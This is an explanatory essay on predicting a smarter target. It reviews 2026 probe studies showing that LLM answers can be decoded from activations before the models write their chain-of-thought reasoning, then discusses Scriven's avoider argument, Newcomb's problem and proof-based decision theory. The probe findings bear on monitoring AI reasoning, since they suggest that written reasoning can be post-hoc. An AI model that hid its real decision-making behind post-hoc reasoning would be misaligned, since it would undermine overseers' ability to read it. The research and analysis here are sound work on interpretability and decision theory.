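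In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed five small models just before they began to reason about yes-or-no questions, to predict their answers. They measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random question the model will answer "yes" than to one it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Across the five models, the AUC was at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for statements about sport, and only 0.69 to 0.88 for logic problems, where the models gained the most from writing out their reasoning.

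The same method can predict some decisions about actions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search function. The probes had an AUC above 0.9 before the model began writing its reasoning, and these early predictions matched those made at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

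An early reading can be accurate even if the answer can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its correct answers about anachronisms, although the probes had predicted those answers almost perfectly. Presumably a model's own reasoning usually supports the answer it was already likely to give, so the early prediction is usually right.

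How early a large model's answer can be predicted also depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B as the models worked on multiple-choice questions. On a test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probes could predict the final answer early on. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. On hard science questions, the probes began near chance and improved as the reasoning continued. On the easier test, another language model that could read only the written reasoning took longer than the probes to identify the answer.

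A predictor can also interrupt the model and make it answer at once. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence of reasoning. For one small model, Qwen3-4B, the answer changed on 32% of questions overall, but the rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Answer changed at least once | Answer changed, ignoring brief flips |
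|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 41.4% | 33.0% |
| Writing a search query | 46.5% | 37.0% |
| Mathematics with numerical answers | 80.6% | 76.5% |

If a model's answer never changes, the answer it gives before any reasoning is also its final answer. A predictor who asked for an immediate answer would therefore be right at least 97.7% of the time about tools, but might be right only 19.4% of the time about mathematics. The true figures may be higher, because some answers change and then change back.

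When answers change, they often settle long before the reasoning ends. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied only problems where reasoning made a large difference. Google's Gemma 4 often reached its final answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b took until 43% to 68%. The switch to the final answer usually happened in a single sentence. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning before that point, the answer stayed the same in 61% of cases, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after it.

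*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had gpt-oss-20b choose moves in a grid where it had to find a key and unlock a door. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave its eventual move a probability of 0.35, compared with 0.25 for a random guess among four directions. By the last quarter, that probability was 0.92. When the model stated its decision in writing, its preference had typically settled 523 tokens earlier. At 50 tokens a second, a predictor who forced an answer as soon as the preference settled would have a lead of more than ten seconds.

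Some decisions form much later. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe's AUC was 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three quarters of a model's reasoning, about the same as predicting from the text alone. The AUC rose to 0.976 at the very end.

A probe can also pick up something other than the final answer. A model that is about to write a name must have information about that name in its activations, even if it will reject the candidate a moment later. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this just before models mentioned a wrong candidate. For Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the next name correctly 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained to find the final answer at the same points, was right 22.1% of the time, barely better than the 18.6% expected from guessing. Sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, a probe did no better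 than chance, but one token before, it was right 86% of the time. The pattern reversed in the paper's experiment with a different model, test and kind of probe. Mistaking an upcoming name for the final answer is also less of a worry for readings taken before any reasoning, when the model isn't about to name an answer.

None of these probes could have solved the problems itself. The simplest ones only compare the model's activations with an average from earlier examples. The target solves the problems, and the predictor reads the result from the target's activations before the target outputs it.

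### Examining the target before it changes

A predictor may also get access long before the target starts to think about the choice. Suppose the target is a short program at noon. It reads a library of books and rewrites itself many times, and by midnight, when it faces Newcomb's boxes, it is far more intelligent than the predictor, which can't follow its reasoning. But if the original program contained a rule to take one box, and every rewrite kept that rule, a predictor that read the program at noon can still forecast the choice correctly.

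The forecast depends on the relevant disposition surviving, but almost everything else can change. Learning at noon only that the program's goal is money wouldn't help, since one-boxers and two-boxers share that goal. A predictor with the same books and a fast enough computer could instead simulate the whole process in advance.

In Newcomb's problem, even a causal decision theorist would want to become a one-boxer before the predictor examines them, because a predictor who detects this disposition will put $1 million in the box. Once the box is full, the theorist would gain $1,000 by switching back to taking both boxes. An early forecast is therefore much safer if the target can't undo the disposition.

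Neal's rules let people reconsider after the examination and reach a different conclusion. In reply to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, he argues that people can come to a view quite different from the one they held before. Spohn holds that a person's view is already latent before the prediction, even if they have never considered the question, and that thinking about it only reveals that view. In the experiments with language models, Qwen3-4B's reasoning almost never changed its choice of tool, but it usually changed its answers in mathematics.

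Let s be the probability that the target's disposition persists until the choice. If the forecast is right with probability a when the disposition persists and with probability b when it doesn't, its overall accuracy is

s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose a is 0.95, b is 0.5, and the disposition has a 2% chance of changing each month. The forecast is then 94% accurate for a choice one month later, 85% after a year and 63% after five years. If a changed disposition usually leads to the opposite choice, so that b is 0.1, accuracy after five years falls to 35%, well below what a Newcomb predictor needs.

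A longer lead time gives the predictor more time to compute, but also gives the target more time to change. In this example, with b at 0.5, a predictor might spend a year on an analysis that raises a to 0.99. Its forecast would be only 88% accurate when the target chooses, worse than the quick forecast made a month before. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports a similar problem over a shorter timescale. A probe can predict much of a model's behaviour from the model's internal representation of the input, but the probe's predictions are less reliable when the model writes more.

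Early measurements can also mislead if they come from a different situation than the one being predicted. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated what models valued from their answers to separate questions, then used the estimates to predict their choices in the final round of several games. Every model earned more for itself in every game than these estimates predicted. The models weren't retrained in between, so a disposition can fail to carry over to a new situation even when the target hasn't changed.

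### Moving first

The predictor can avoid much of this uncertainty by making its own move early and letting the target see it. Suppose two players can share $100. The first proposes a split, and the second either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If the first player demands $90 and can't withdraw the demand, it can easily predict that a target that cares only about money will accept, because $10 is better than nothing. Greater intelligence doesn't make this target harder to predict. In one number-writing game, the weaker player even gains because the stronger one can foresee its move.

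Moving first works only if the target sees the move and believes it is final. The predictor also has to be right about what the target wants, since many people would turn down $10 if they found the offer insulting. If the target has already committed to refusing anything below $50, and has made this known, then the target is the one who moved first.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem moves first, but the target can't see the move and so can't respond to it. Showing the target what is in the box would reveal the forecast, and some targets would then defy it.

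## Targets that try not to be predicted

A target that wants to defy a forecast doesn't need to see it if it can work out the forecast for itself. The philosopher Michael Scriven used this possibility to argue that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, no matter how much the predictor knows or how well it calculates. If he was right, no amount of extra time, computation or data would guarantee success against such a target.

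### Scriven's argument

*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) began with predictions that people defeat once they learn of them. When an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record, the driver can infer, without being told, that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong. Scriven then considered a target who gets no hint from the predictor but has the same information as the predictor.

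His avoider cares more about surprising the predictor than about the merits of the options. In Newcomb's problem, the options differ by only $1,000 once the predictor has filled the opaque box or left it empty, so anyone who would pay more than that to prove the predictor wrong would behave like an avoider. The argument then goes like this:

1. The predictor calculates from its information which option the avoider will choose.
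2. The avoider knows what that information is, and can calculate everything that follows from it about its own choice before it has to choose.
3. The avoider repeats the predictor's calculation and learns the forecast.
4. The avoider chooses a different option, so the forecast is false.

The predictor's information therefore leads either to a false forecast or to none. Sealing the forecast in an envelope wouldn't help, because there is no true forecast to put in it. Scriven distinguishes secret predictions, which "are still predictions", from "unmakable ones", which are not.

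The predictor can't succeed by working out its forecast and then reversing it, as many people suggest, because the avoider can repeat that reversal, and any further ones, and defy the final forecast. A second predictor could do better by watching the first and forecasting the opposite. Scriven accepts that an avoider with n options can be sure of defeating only n − 1 predictors, so an avoider with two options can't prove both of these predictors wrong.

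Another objection is that if a predictor knew everything about a person, the person would have to do what the predictor said. Scriven answers with an experiment in which someone guesses aloud which way he will turn his head, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of them matched is below one in 1,000, so he has almost certainly defied at least one such prediction. He also notes that it is easy to program a computer to behave this way.

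### The assumption that both sides can finish

Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the argument depends on a hidden premise. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor had enough computation to finish its work. Otherwise it shows only that this predictor wasn't good enough. The avoider also has to finish repeating the predictor's work, or it won't know which prediction to defy.

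To forecast the avoider, the predictor has to work out what the avoider's calculation will lead it to do, so the more the avoider calculates, the more the predictor must calculate. The avoider has to repeat the predictor's calculation, so it must also calculate more when the predictor does. Scriven assumed that there is some pair of amounts of calculation with which both sides can finish. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise.

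Lewis and Richardson illustrate the premise with two graphs. The horizontal axis shows how much calculation the avoider can do, and the vertical axis shows the same for the predictor. The predictor finishes in a region towards the top left, where it can do much more calculation than the avoider, and the avoider finishes in a region towards the bottom right. In the graph where the premise is true, the two regions overlap in the upper right corner, so both sides can finish if both can do enough calculation. In the graph where it is false, the regions never meet, however far the axes extend, and neither side finishes in the gap between them. Lewis and Richardson compare this to an arms race in which each country's needs depend on the other's weapons, and there may or may not be a pair of arsenals that satisfies both.

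In a simple case with no overlap, each side needs one more step than the other has. If the predictor has p steps and the avoider has a, the predictor finishes when p ≥ a + 1 and the avoider finishes when a ≥ p + 1. They cannot both finish, because p would then have to be at least p + 2.

| Predictor's steps | Avoider's steps | Who finishes | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 100 | Predictor | The forecast is right |
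| 100 | 100 | Neither | Both sides guess |
| 100 | 101 | Avoider | The predictor guesses, and the avoider defies any guess it can work out |

In the last row, the predictor could flip a coin so that the avoider can't work out its guess. The predictor would then be right half the time, which is just short of the accuracy required in Newcomb's problem.

The Compatibility Premise would be true if each side needed only half the other's steps plus ten, since both could then finish in 20 steps. But then a predictor with perfect information and flawless calculation would reach a false conclusion, which is a contradiction. Lewis and Richardson therefore treat Scriven's argument as a proof that the premise is false. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem has the same structure.

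Two statements survive:

- For any given avoider, some predictor can do enough calculation to predict it.
- For any given predictor, some avoider can do enough calculation to escape it.

These don't establish the Compatibility Premise, although they are easily combined into the similar-sounding claim that both sides can do enough calculation. Inferring the premise from them is like arguing that, because every number has a larger one, two numbers could each be larger than the other. Scriven wanted an avoider that no possible predictor could predict, but his argument only provides a different avoider for each predictor. Hibbard's game between programs had the same result.

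A predictor can therefore succeed against a far more intelligent target that is trying not to be predicted, if the predictor can do more calculation. This is harder in Newcomb's problem because the target has plenty of time to think. The predictor might have an hour before it must fill the box, and the target might then have a day to choose. If each side needs one more step of calculation than the other to succeed, the predictor needs a computer more than 24 times as fast as the target's.

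### An avoider without limits

Scriven could avoid the Compatibility Premise by supposing that the avoider has no limit. The avoider would delay its choice until it had either reproduced the forecast or found that the predictor couldn't finish. No predictor with finite computation could correctly predict its choice.

Lewis and Richardson accept that an avoider's limit could be as high as anyone likes, but they don't accept that an avoider could have no limit. If an avoider could be unlimited, so could a predictor. Suppose the two face each other and neither stops until it has finished calculating. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. The premise is false, so neither ever finishes. An unlimited avoider would therefore have to be capable of endless calculation, which Lewis and Richardson don't think is possible even in principle.

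Scriven's own conditions give the avoider a deadline, so it would have to be unlimited in speed.

### When the predictor has to reveal its forecast

Extra computation stops helping if the predictor has to show the target its forecast. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács imagines a superintelligent predictor in front of a box with a red bulb and a blue bulb. At 11:59, the predictor presses a red or blue button to record which bulb it expects to light up at noon. The box has no intelligence, only a simple circuit that detects which button was pressed and lights the other bulb. The predictor will be wrong even if it knows every law of physics, understands the circuit perfectly and has unlimited computing power.

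Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. If the universe is deterministic, its past and its laws settle which bulb will light, so a predictor that knew both should be able to name the bulb. Philosophers disagree about why it can't.

According to Takács, Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers argued in 2010 that a predictor faces this problem only if it is part of the same universe as its target. The past already determines which button the predictor will press and which bulb will light. A correct forecast requires the two to match, and the circuit ensures that they don't. An observer outside the universe, whose forecast had no effect on anything in it, could foresee both events. For the same reason, a bystander in the room who sees the predictor press the blue button can be confident that the red bulb will light, as long as nobody feeds the bystander's forecast into the circuit.

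Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, accepts that the paradox arises only if the predictor is inside the universe, but doesn't think this explains why such a predictor can't exist alongside the box. He also mentions philosophers who think no explanation is needed, because a correct forecast that makes itself false is a logical impossibility.

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) argues that the problem comes from the order of causes, so faster calculation doesn't solve it. The forecast is one of the causes of the event it is about, so the predictor would have to predict its own prediction, update on the result, and then start again. For example, a machine asked whether the answer it is about to display is "no" will be wrong whether it displays "yes" or "no". In *Author Response to Commentaries*,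 she extends this to anything that represents the world from within, since its own activity will interfere with what it is trying to represent.

Ismael also argues that determinism never implied that a perfect predictor could exist inside the universe. Past events settle a future event only if nothing else exists that could interfere with it, and nobody inside the universe can be sure of having a complete list of what exists. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could predict everything with certainty, but it does less to explain the failure with the bulbs, because a bystander can predict which one will light without such a list. Dorst similarly points out that a builder can make measurement errors harmless by designing a device that works the same way wherever a lever sits within a certain range. The interference seems to be the important part of Ismael's explanation.

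Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox of predictability to Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself stop, then does the opposite. Gijsbers argues that the paradox has the same structure. According to Takács, Gijsbers thinks that moving the predictor outside the universe doesn't help, because a target that can run the outside predictor's method can defy that predictor too.

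Takács sides with Gijsbers and reports that Rummens rejected Gijsbers's argument in 2024 as an artificial mathematical construction with no bearing on physical agents. Ismael also denies that limits on computation cause the prediction to fail. Even someone who had solved the halting problem couldn't give a correct forecast to a target that will do the opposite of any forecast it receives.

Much of this disagreement comes from treating two different situations as one. The box with the bulbs doesn't calculate anything, so Ismael must be right that computation isn't the obstacle there. Scriven's avoider has to calculate the forecast for itself, so Gijsbers is right that the predictor's location doesn't matter, only whether the avoider can run the predictor's method. But Turing's proof puts no limit on how long a program may run. If the avoider must choose by noon, a fast enough predictor can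 simulate everything the avoider will do before then, using a calculation too long for the avoider to repeat. Lewis and Richardson's reply therefore still works for a predictor that can keep its forecast secret.

### Keeping the forecast secret

Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, argues that Newcomb's problem can't exist unless the forecast is kept secret from the target. A target that knew the forecast could defy it, so the predictor could no longer be reliable for every choice the target might make. The target would only need to be able to follow a simple rule, not have any special kind of free will.

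Other people can know the forecast as long as the target doesn't. Cavalcanti points out that in Newcomb's problem, a friend who can see into the boxes would recommend taking both whether or not the million was there, so the target learns nothing about the forecast from the advice.

An AI system that could read the relevant parts of its own program might work out what the predictor must have forecast. Cavalcanti thinks this wouldn't help it win more money in Newcomb's problem because, like the philosophy student in Neal's story, it would no longer be facing Newcomb's problem. He compares this to an argument about a gene that causes both a desire to smoke and cancer. Someone who feels the desire has already learned the bad news about the gene and learns nothing more by lighting a cigarette. A target that knows everything the predictor used is in the same position.

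Keeping a forecast secret from the target works only if the target can't work it out for itself. The predictor therefore also needs something the target can't copy, such as a longer calculation or data the target doesn't know about. Scriven says that a target that is trying to avoid prediction can still be predictable if it wrongly believes it knows all the relevant data the predictor has.

The avoider can also fail by overestimating what the predictor knows. Suppose the predictor has only a record of the avoider's past choices, which suggests that the avoider will take one box. The avoider assumes that the predictor has also read its diary, which suggests that it will take both. It therefore expects a forecast of two boxes and takes one instead, as the predictor actually forecast. A more sophisticated avoider may be more likely to make this mistake, because it can think of more things that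 the predictor might know.

Scriven argues that an avoider can counter hidden data by hiring its own observers, since what one observer can learn about it, another may learn too. That won't work if the predictor's data came from an examination that nobody can repeat, such as a scan of the target as it was last year. But a predictor reveals its advantage by using it, because a target that keeps losing will realise that the predictor knows something. The target may then improve its own calculation or start choosing at random. Scriven therefore advises predictors with secret data to save it until there is a great deal to gain. A one-off Newcomb's problem suits such a predictor well, because the target has no chance to adapt after losing.

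### Choosing at random

A target that can't reproduce the forecast can still flip a coin. Suppose the predictor forecasts one box with probability f, and the target flips a fair coin after the predictor has committed itself. The chance that the forecast is right is

f × 0.5 + (1 − f) × 0.5 = 0.5.

The answer is the same for every value of f, so no amount of computation or data can improve it. With n equally likely options, the predictor is right 1/n of the time.

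A biased method makes the predictor right more often, but it doesn't make the forecasts more useful in Newcomb's problem. If the target rolls a die and takes one box on any number from one to four, a predictor that always forecasts one box will be right two thirds of the time. Like the predictor that forecast one-boxing for everybody, it isn't accurate enough, because it is wrong whenever the target takes both boxes. This is true for any bias, since the forecast carries no information about how the die will land.

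The randomness has to be real and hidden from the predictor. A pseudo-random formula isn't enough, as in Hibbard's game, and even dice are predictable in principle. Scriven suggests using a quantum device, which on the standard view nobody can predict even in principle. But a random result doesn't help if the predictor sees it in time to act on it. A target that flips a coin in the morning and writes down the result can lose to anyone who reads the note before filling the box, so it should wait to flip the coin until the predictor can no longer act.

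Scriven also thought it was fairly easy to invent a mental procedure that is no more predictable than a roulette wheel. He seems to have been too optimistic about people who just try to be random in their heads, judging by the machines that Hagelbarger and Shannon built. A fixed procedure that uses something outside the person, such as the last digit on a stranger's receipt, would probably work better.

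An avoider does worse by choosing at random than by working out the forecast and defying it, but the difference shrinks as the number of options grows. If surprising the predictor is worth $2,000 to the avoider, defying a known forecast earns all of it, while choosing at random earns an average of $1,000 with two options and $1,980 with 100. Scriven adds that an avoider can often create more options. In his example, a defender can protect only one city from a nuclear attack and has a 75% chance of stopping the missile if it guesses the right one. If the attacker chooses a city at random, the defence succeeds 37.5% of the time with two cities and 15% with five.

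Lewis and Richardson point out that an avoider that randomises is only as unpredictable as the device it uses, so randomising doesn't support Scriven's claim that there is something essentially unpredictable about human choice.

Nozick blocked this defence in his original version of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor expects the target to choose by a method such as flipping a coin, it leaves the opaque box empty. It only needs to foresee that the target will flip a coin, not how the coin will land. The target then gets nothing if it takes only the opaque box and $1,000 if it takes both. That averages $500, half of what a target that always takes both boxes gets. Flipping a coin doesn't prove the predictor wrong either, because the predictor forecast that the target would choose at random.

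The rule still discourages randomising if the predictor sometimes fails to recognise a randomiser. If the predictor recognises 90% of randomisers and fills the box half the time for the rest, a randomiser can expect $50,500. That is far more than the $500 it could expect if randomisers were always recognised, but only about a twentieth of what a target gets when the predictor correctly foresees that it will take one box.

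Cavalcanti describes a version in which randomising costs the target money even without a special rule against it. There are a million closed boxes and an open one containing $1,000, and the target may take one closed box, with or without the open one. If the predictor expects the target to leave the open box, it puts $1,000,000 in the closed box it expects the target to pick. A target that picks a closed box at random will almost certainly escape prediction, but its chance of finding the money is one in a million, so its pick is worth $1 on average.

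## Targets that can simulate their predictor

Scriven's avoider used its extra computation to work out the forecast and act against it. A much weaker predictor can still foresee the choice of a target that only wants money, even if that target has just as much extra computation and learns exactly what the predictor did.

Gary Drescher posed a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, and Vladimir Slepnev published a formal version in 2011. In this problem, the predictor has too little computing power to simulate the target, but it knows how much power the target has and which decision theory the target follows. The target has enough power to simulate the predictor in full.

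Drescher's target follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, explain that a UDT agent asks what would happen if its own decision algorithm produced a given answer. If a predictor has run a copy of that algorithm, the copy and the original must agree, so a UDT agent in the ordinary Newcomb's problem takes one box. In Drescher's version, things go differently:

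1. The target simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. The probability that the box is full is now either 1 or 0. It stays the same whichever action the target imagines taking.
3. If the box is full, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, the payoffs are $1,000 and $0. The target takes both boxes either way.
4. The predictor can't run the target, but it can work through the first three steps in general terms. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.
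5. The target's simulation shows an empty box, so the target takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

This target takes both boxes whatever forecast it hears, and simulating the predictor has the same effect as hearing the forecast announced. "Two boxes" is therefore the only forecast about it that can come true, and the predictor made that forecast without having to find out what the simulation would show.

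The target misses out on the million because of what it does with the result of its simulation. If it were going to ignore the result and take one box, and the predictor could tell this from its design, the same weak predictor would correctly forecast one-boxing. The extra computing power seems to make the target poorer because a UDT agent too weak to simulate the predictor could still treat the forecast as depending on its choice, take one box and collect the million.

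Some people in the forum discussions thought the problem was badly posed. One objected that the forecast depends on the target when we work out what the predictor does, but not when we work out what the target does. Another compared the predictor to a rock that leaves the box empty no matter who is choosing. The reply to the rock comparison is that the predictor reasons from the target's decision theory, so it would make a different forecast about a different kind of target. This also answers much of the first objection. The forecast depends on how the target decides, but the target treats it as a fixed fact once it has calculated it.

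### The formal systems PA and ZFC

The fourth step above does not explain how a weak predictor could be certain of its conclusion. In 2015, the forum contributor orthonormal published two models that make the reasoning exact. In both, the predictor and the target decide by searching for mathematical proofs, and they use two different sets of axioms.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a set of axioms about the whole numbers, covering addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Logicians can represent programs as numbers, so PA can also prove statements about programs, such as "this program outputs 1". If a program finishes, PA can prove what it outputs, because a proof can list each step the program takes.

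ZFC, short for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is a much stronger system. Its axioms are about sets, and they suffice for nearly all ordinary mathematics. ZFC can prove that PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves about numbers is true. The proof first shows that there is a set of all whole numbers, then that PA's axioms are true of that set and that PA's rules of inference never lead from true statements to a false one.

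PA can't prove this about itself. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't even prove its own consistency. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent either. If it could, ZFC could prove its own consistency too, because ZFC can prove everything PA can, and Gödel's theorem rules that out.

Someone using ZFC can argue that if PA proves a program outputs 1, the program does output 1. They can therefore draw conclusions about a PA user's decisions without repeating that user's search.

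### When the target has the stronger axioms

Both of orthonormal's targets use a version of UDT based on proofs. Each target first looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise it looks for a proof that an action leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. If all four searches fail, it takes both boxes. Soares and Fallenstein give a general form of this algorithm. They note that it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a search will ever succeed, because a search through infinitely many proofs may never end. Limiting the length of the proofs removes this need.

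In the first model, the target uses ZFC but considers only proofs of length N or less. The predictor uses PA with no limit on proof length. It stops when it has proved either that the target takes one box or that the target takes both. It fills the box in the first case and leaves it empty in the second.

1. The target's search is finite, so PA can prove whatever the target ends up doing. ZFC can prove this, and it can also prove that PA is sound. ZFC therefore proves that the target takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does.
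2. The predictor fills the box if it finds that PA proof. So ZFC also proves that the box is full exactly when the target takes one box.
3. The target's search for $1,001,000 fails. If it had found a proof, it would have acted on it, the predictor would have foreseen the action, and the target would have got no more than $1,000,000. ZFC would then have proved something false.
4. The search for $1,000,000 succeeds, because step 2 shows that taking one box leads to it. The target takes one box.
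5. The predictor eventually finds a PA proof of this, and fills the box.

The proof in step 2 has to include the number N but not the steps of the target's search, so its length grows only with the logarithm of N. If N goes from a million to a trillion, the proof gets roughly twice as long. It therefore fits within the target's limit if N is large enough.

The target can't simulate the predictor in this model. The predictor succeeds by computing for long enough to follow everything the target does, as the earlier results on computation would suggest.

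### When the predictor has the stronger axioms

In the second model, the predictor and the target swap methods. The predictor uses ZFC and considers only proofs of length N or less. If it can't prove what the target will do, it leaves the box empty. The target uses PA with no limit on proof length, so it can reproduce the predictor's entire search.

1. Suppose the box is full. PA can prove this by listing the steps of the predictor's search, and so it can prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. It can't prove that taking one box pays that much, since the target would act on the proof and get only $1,000,000. The target takes both.
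2. Suppose the box is empty. PA can prove that taking both boxes pays $1,000. It can't prove that any action pays more, because the target would act on that proof too, and the proof would turn out to be false. The target again takes both.
3. ZFC can prove each of these two steps, because it can prove that PA is sound. It follows that the target takes both boxes in every case.
4. This proof is short enough for the predictor to find. The predictor leaves the box empty, and the target takes both boxes.

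The argument covers both things the predictor might do, so the predictor doesn't need to know its own forecast before making it. This avoids the loop that Ismael describes.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | PA, no limit | ZFC, proofs up to length N |
| Target | ZFC, proofs up to length N | PA, no limit |
| Forecast and choice | One box | Both boxes |
| Target's payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

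Computation and strong axioms are therefore separate advantages, and either is enough for the predictor to be right. It can use more computation to follow the target's search to the end, or stronger axioms to prove how the search must end without following it. Axioms are more like knowledge than computing power, since adding a few lines of them lets a predictor prove new conclusions without a faster computer.

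The second model's rule for undecided predictors also leaves the box empty, so it could have produced the same result without any proof. The stronger axioms would matter more if the rule filled the box instead. A predictor that couldn't prove PA sound might then fill the box and be wrong, while the predictor with the stronger axioms would still prove that the target takes both boxes.

The second model also depends on the target wanting money. If the target instead always did the opposite of the forecast its simulation showed, it would two-box when the box was full and one-box when it was empty, so the predictor would have no single answer to prove. The predictor would leave the box empty by default, and the target would then one-box, contrary to the implied forecast. Lewis and Richardson's requirement that the predictor out-calculate the target still holds for targets that try to defy the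 forecast.

A commenter on the models notes that in the second one, the target's system cannot prove that the predictor's system is consistent. The target therefore can't rule out that the predictor has "proved" something false about it, so it can't prove that the box would be full if it took only one. The commenter says that one could defend two-boxing on those grounds, but still finds it worrying that the target can prove that one-boxing pays $0 and can't prove that it pays $1,000,000. Slepnev's 2011 version has the same limitation. The second model thus shows a weaker predictor succeeding against a target that has no proof that the predictor is trustworthy, but not what a target with such a proof would do.

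### A game in which the simulator gets one dollar

A person can use the same kind of reasoning without formal proofs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game between a human and a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing.

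The human has heard only that the agent is very good at prediction. They reason that if they write 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, since $1 is better than nothing. The human writes 9 and gets $9, and the agent gets $1.

| Human writes | Agent's best reply | Human gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | Any number | $10 or nothing | Nothing |

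Nine is the highest number the human can write and reliably get money. If the human writes 10, the agent gets nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to write 0 and let the human have the money.

Soares and Fallenstein credit this game to Slepnev's 2011 post. But a commenter, evidently Wei Dai, writes under Chris Leong's 2018 forum post *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* that the game isn't in Slepnev's post and was the commenter's own idea. The commenter believes Drescher then distilled Agent Simulates Predictor from it.

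The human in this game is a predictor as well as a player, and correctly forecasts the move of an agent they could never simulate. The move is easy to predict because the agent simulates the human and writes whatever number goes best with the human's. If the agent couldn't predict the human, it might write 5, and a human who wrote 9 would get nothing.

The human therefore doesn't need to be certain that the agent will foresee their number. Let s be the probability that the agent foresees it and gives the best reply, and suppose that the agent otherwise writes 5. Writing 5 then gets the human $5 for certain, while writing 9 gets them 9 × s dollars on average. Writing 9 is better if s is greater than 5/9, or about 56%.

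One objection is that a sufficiently clever agent would see that conceding invites people to write 9, and so would refuse to be an agent that concedes. The human's forecast assumes that the agent will treat the 9 as settled once it has foreseen it. Someone replied that the proof-based version of UDT does so by definition, although people would like a decision theory that reasons as the objector suggests. The human's forecast of 1 would be wrong for an agent known to refuse. The human therefore needs to know whether the agent treats the 9 as settled, and can't infer this from its intelligence alone.

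### Whether a much weaker predictor can be reliable

The predictors so far have been told how the target decides. In 2019, in the comments on the forum post *Formalising decision theory is hard*, Vanessa Kosoy and Abram Demski argued about whether this assumption is reasonable. Both work on the theory of how AI systems should make decisions.

Kosoy thought it made no sense to assume that a predictor would probably be right the first time it met a far more powerful target, because such a target could simulate the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicted. Kosoy also asked how the target could know that the predictor was reliable. It would have to learn this from experience, for example by meeting many such predictors one after another.

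Demski replied that the target could make itself unpredictable but has no particular motive to do so, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. He imagined a predictor that has the target's source code and time to think before the first round. The predictor would be a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove them and improves with practice. It could learn by working through similar problems in advance, without having seen the target make any real choices.

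Kosoy is right that no weak predictor can be reliable against every more powerful target, as in Hibbard's game. But a predictor in Newcomb's problem only has to be right about the targets it meets, and only slightly more than half the time. Demski's answer meets that standard if most of those targets care about money and the predictor has some accurate information about how they decide. His predictor's success in the first round is still an assumption, because neither Kosoy nor Demski built such a predictor or proved how fast it would learn.

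They had less trouble with repeated play. Suppose the predictor has almost no computing power and always forecasts that the target will do what it did last time. Let d be the value the target places on a dollar in the next round, compared with a dollar now. Taking one box costs the target $1,000 now and puts $1,000,000 in the next round's box, so it is worthwhile if

d × 1,000,000 > 1,000,

or d > 0.001. Only a target that cares about almost nothing beyond the current round would take both boxes. Kosoy argued that such a target should do so, and Demski agreed as long as the predictor's first forecast is fixed in advance.

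If there are 100 rounds and everybody knows it, a target that values the future normally will take one box in the first 99 rounds and both boxes in the last. This very crude predictor is right in rounds 2 through 99 and wrong in round 100.

Demski pointed out that a slightly better predictor would foresee two-boxing in the last round. If the last box will be empty whatever happens in round 99, the target gains nothing by taking only one box in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The better predictor would forecast two-boxing many times and be right each time, but the target would earn far less than it does with the crude predictor.

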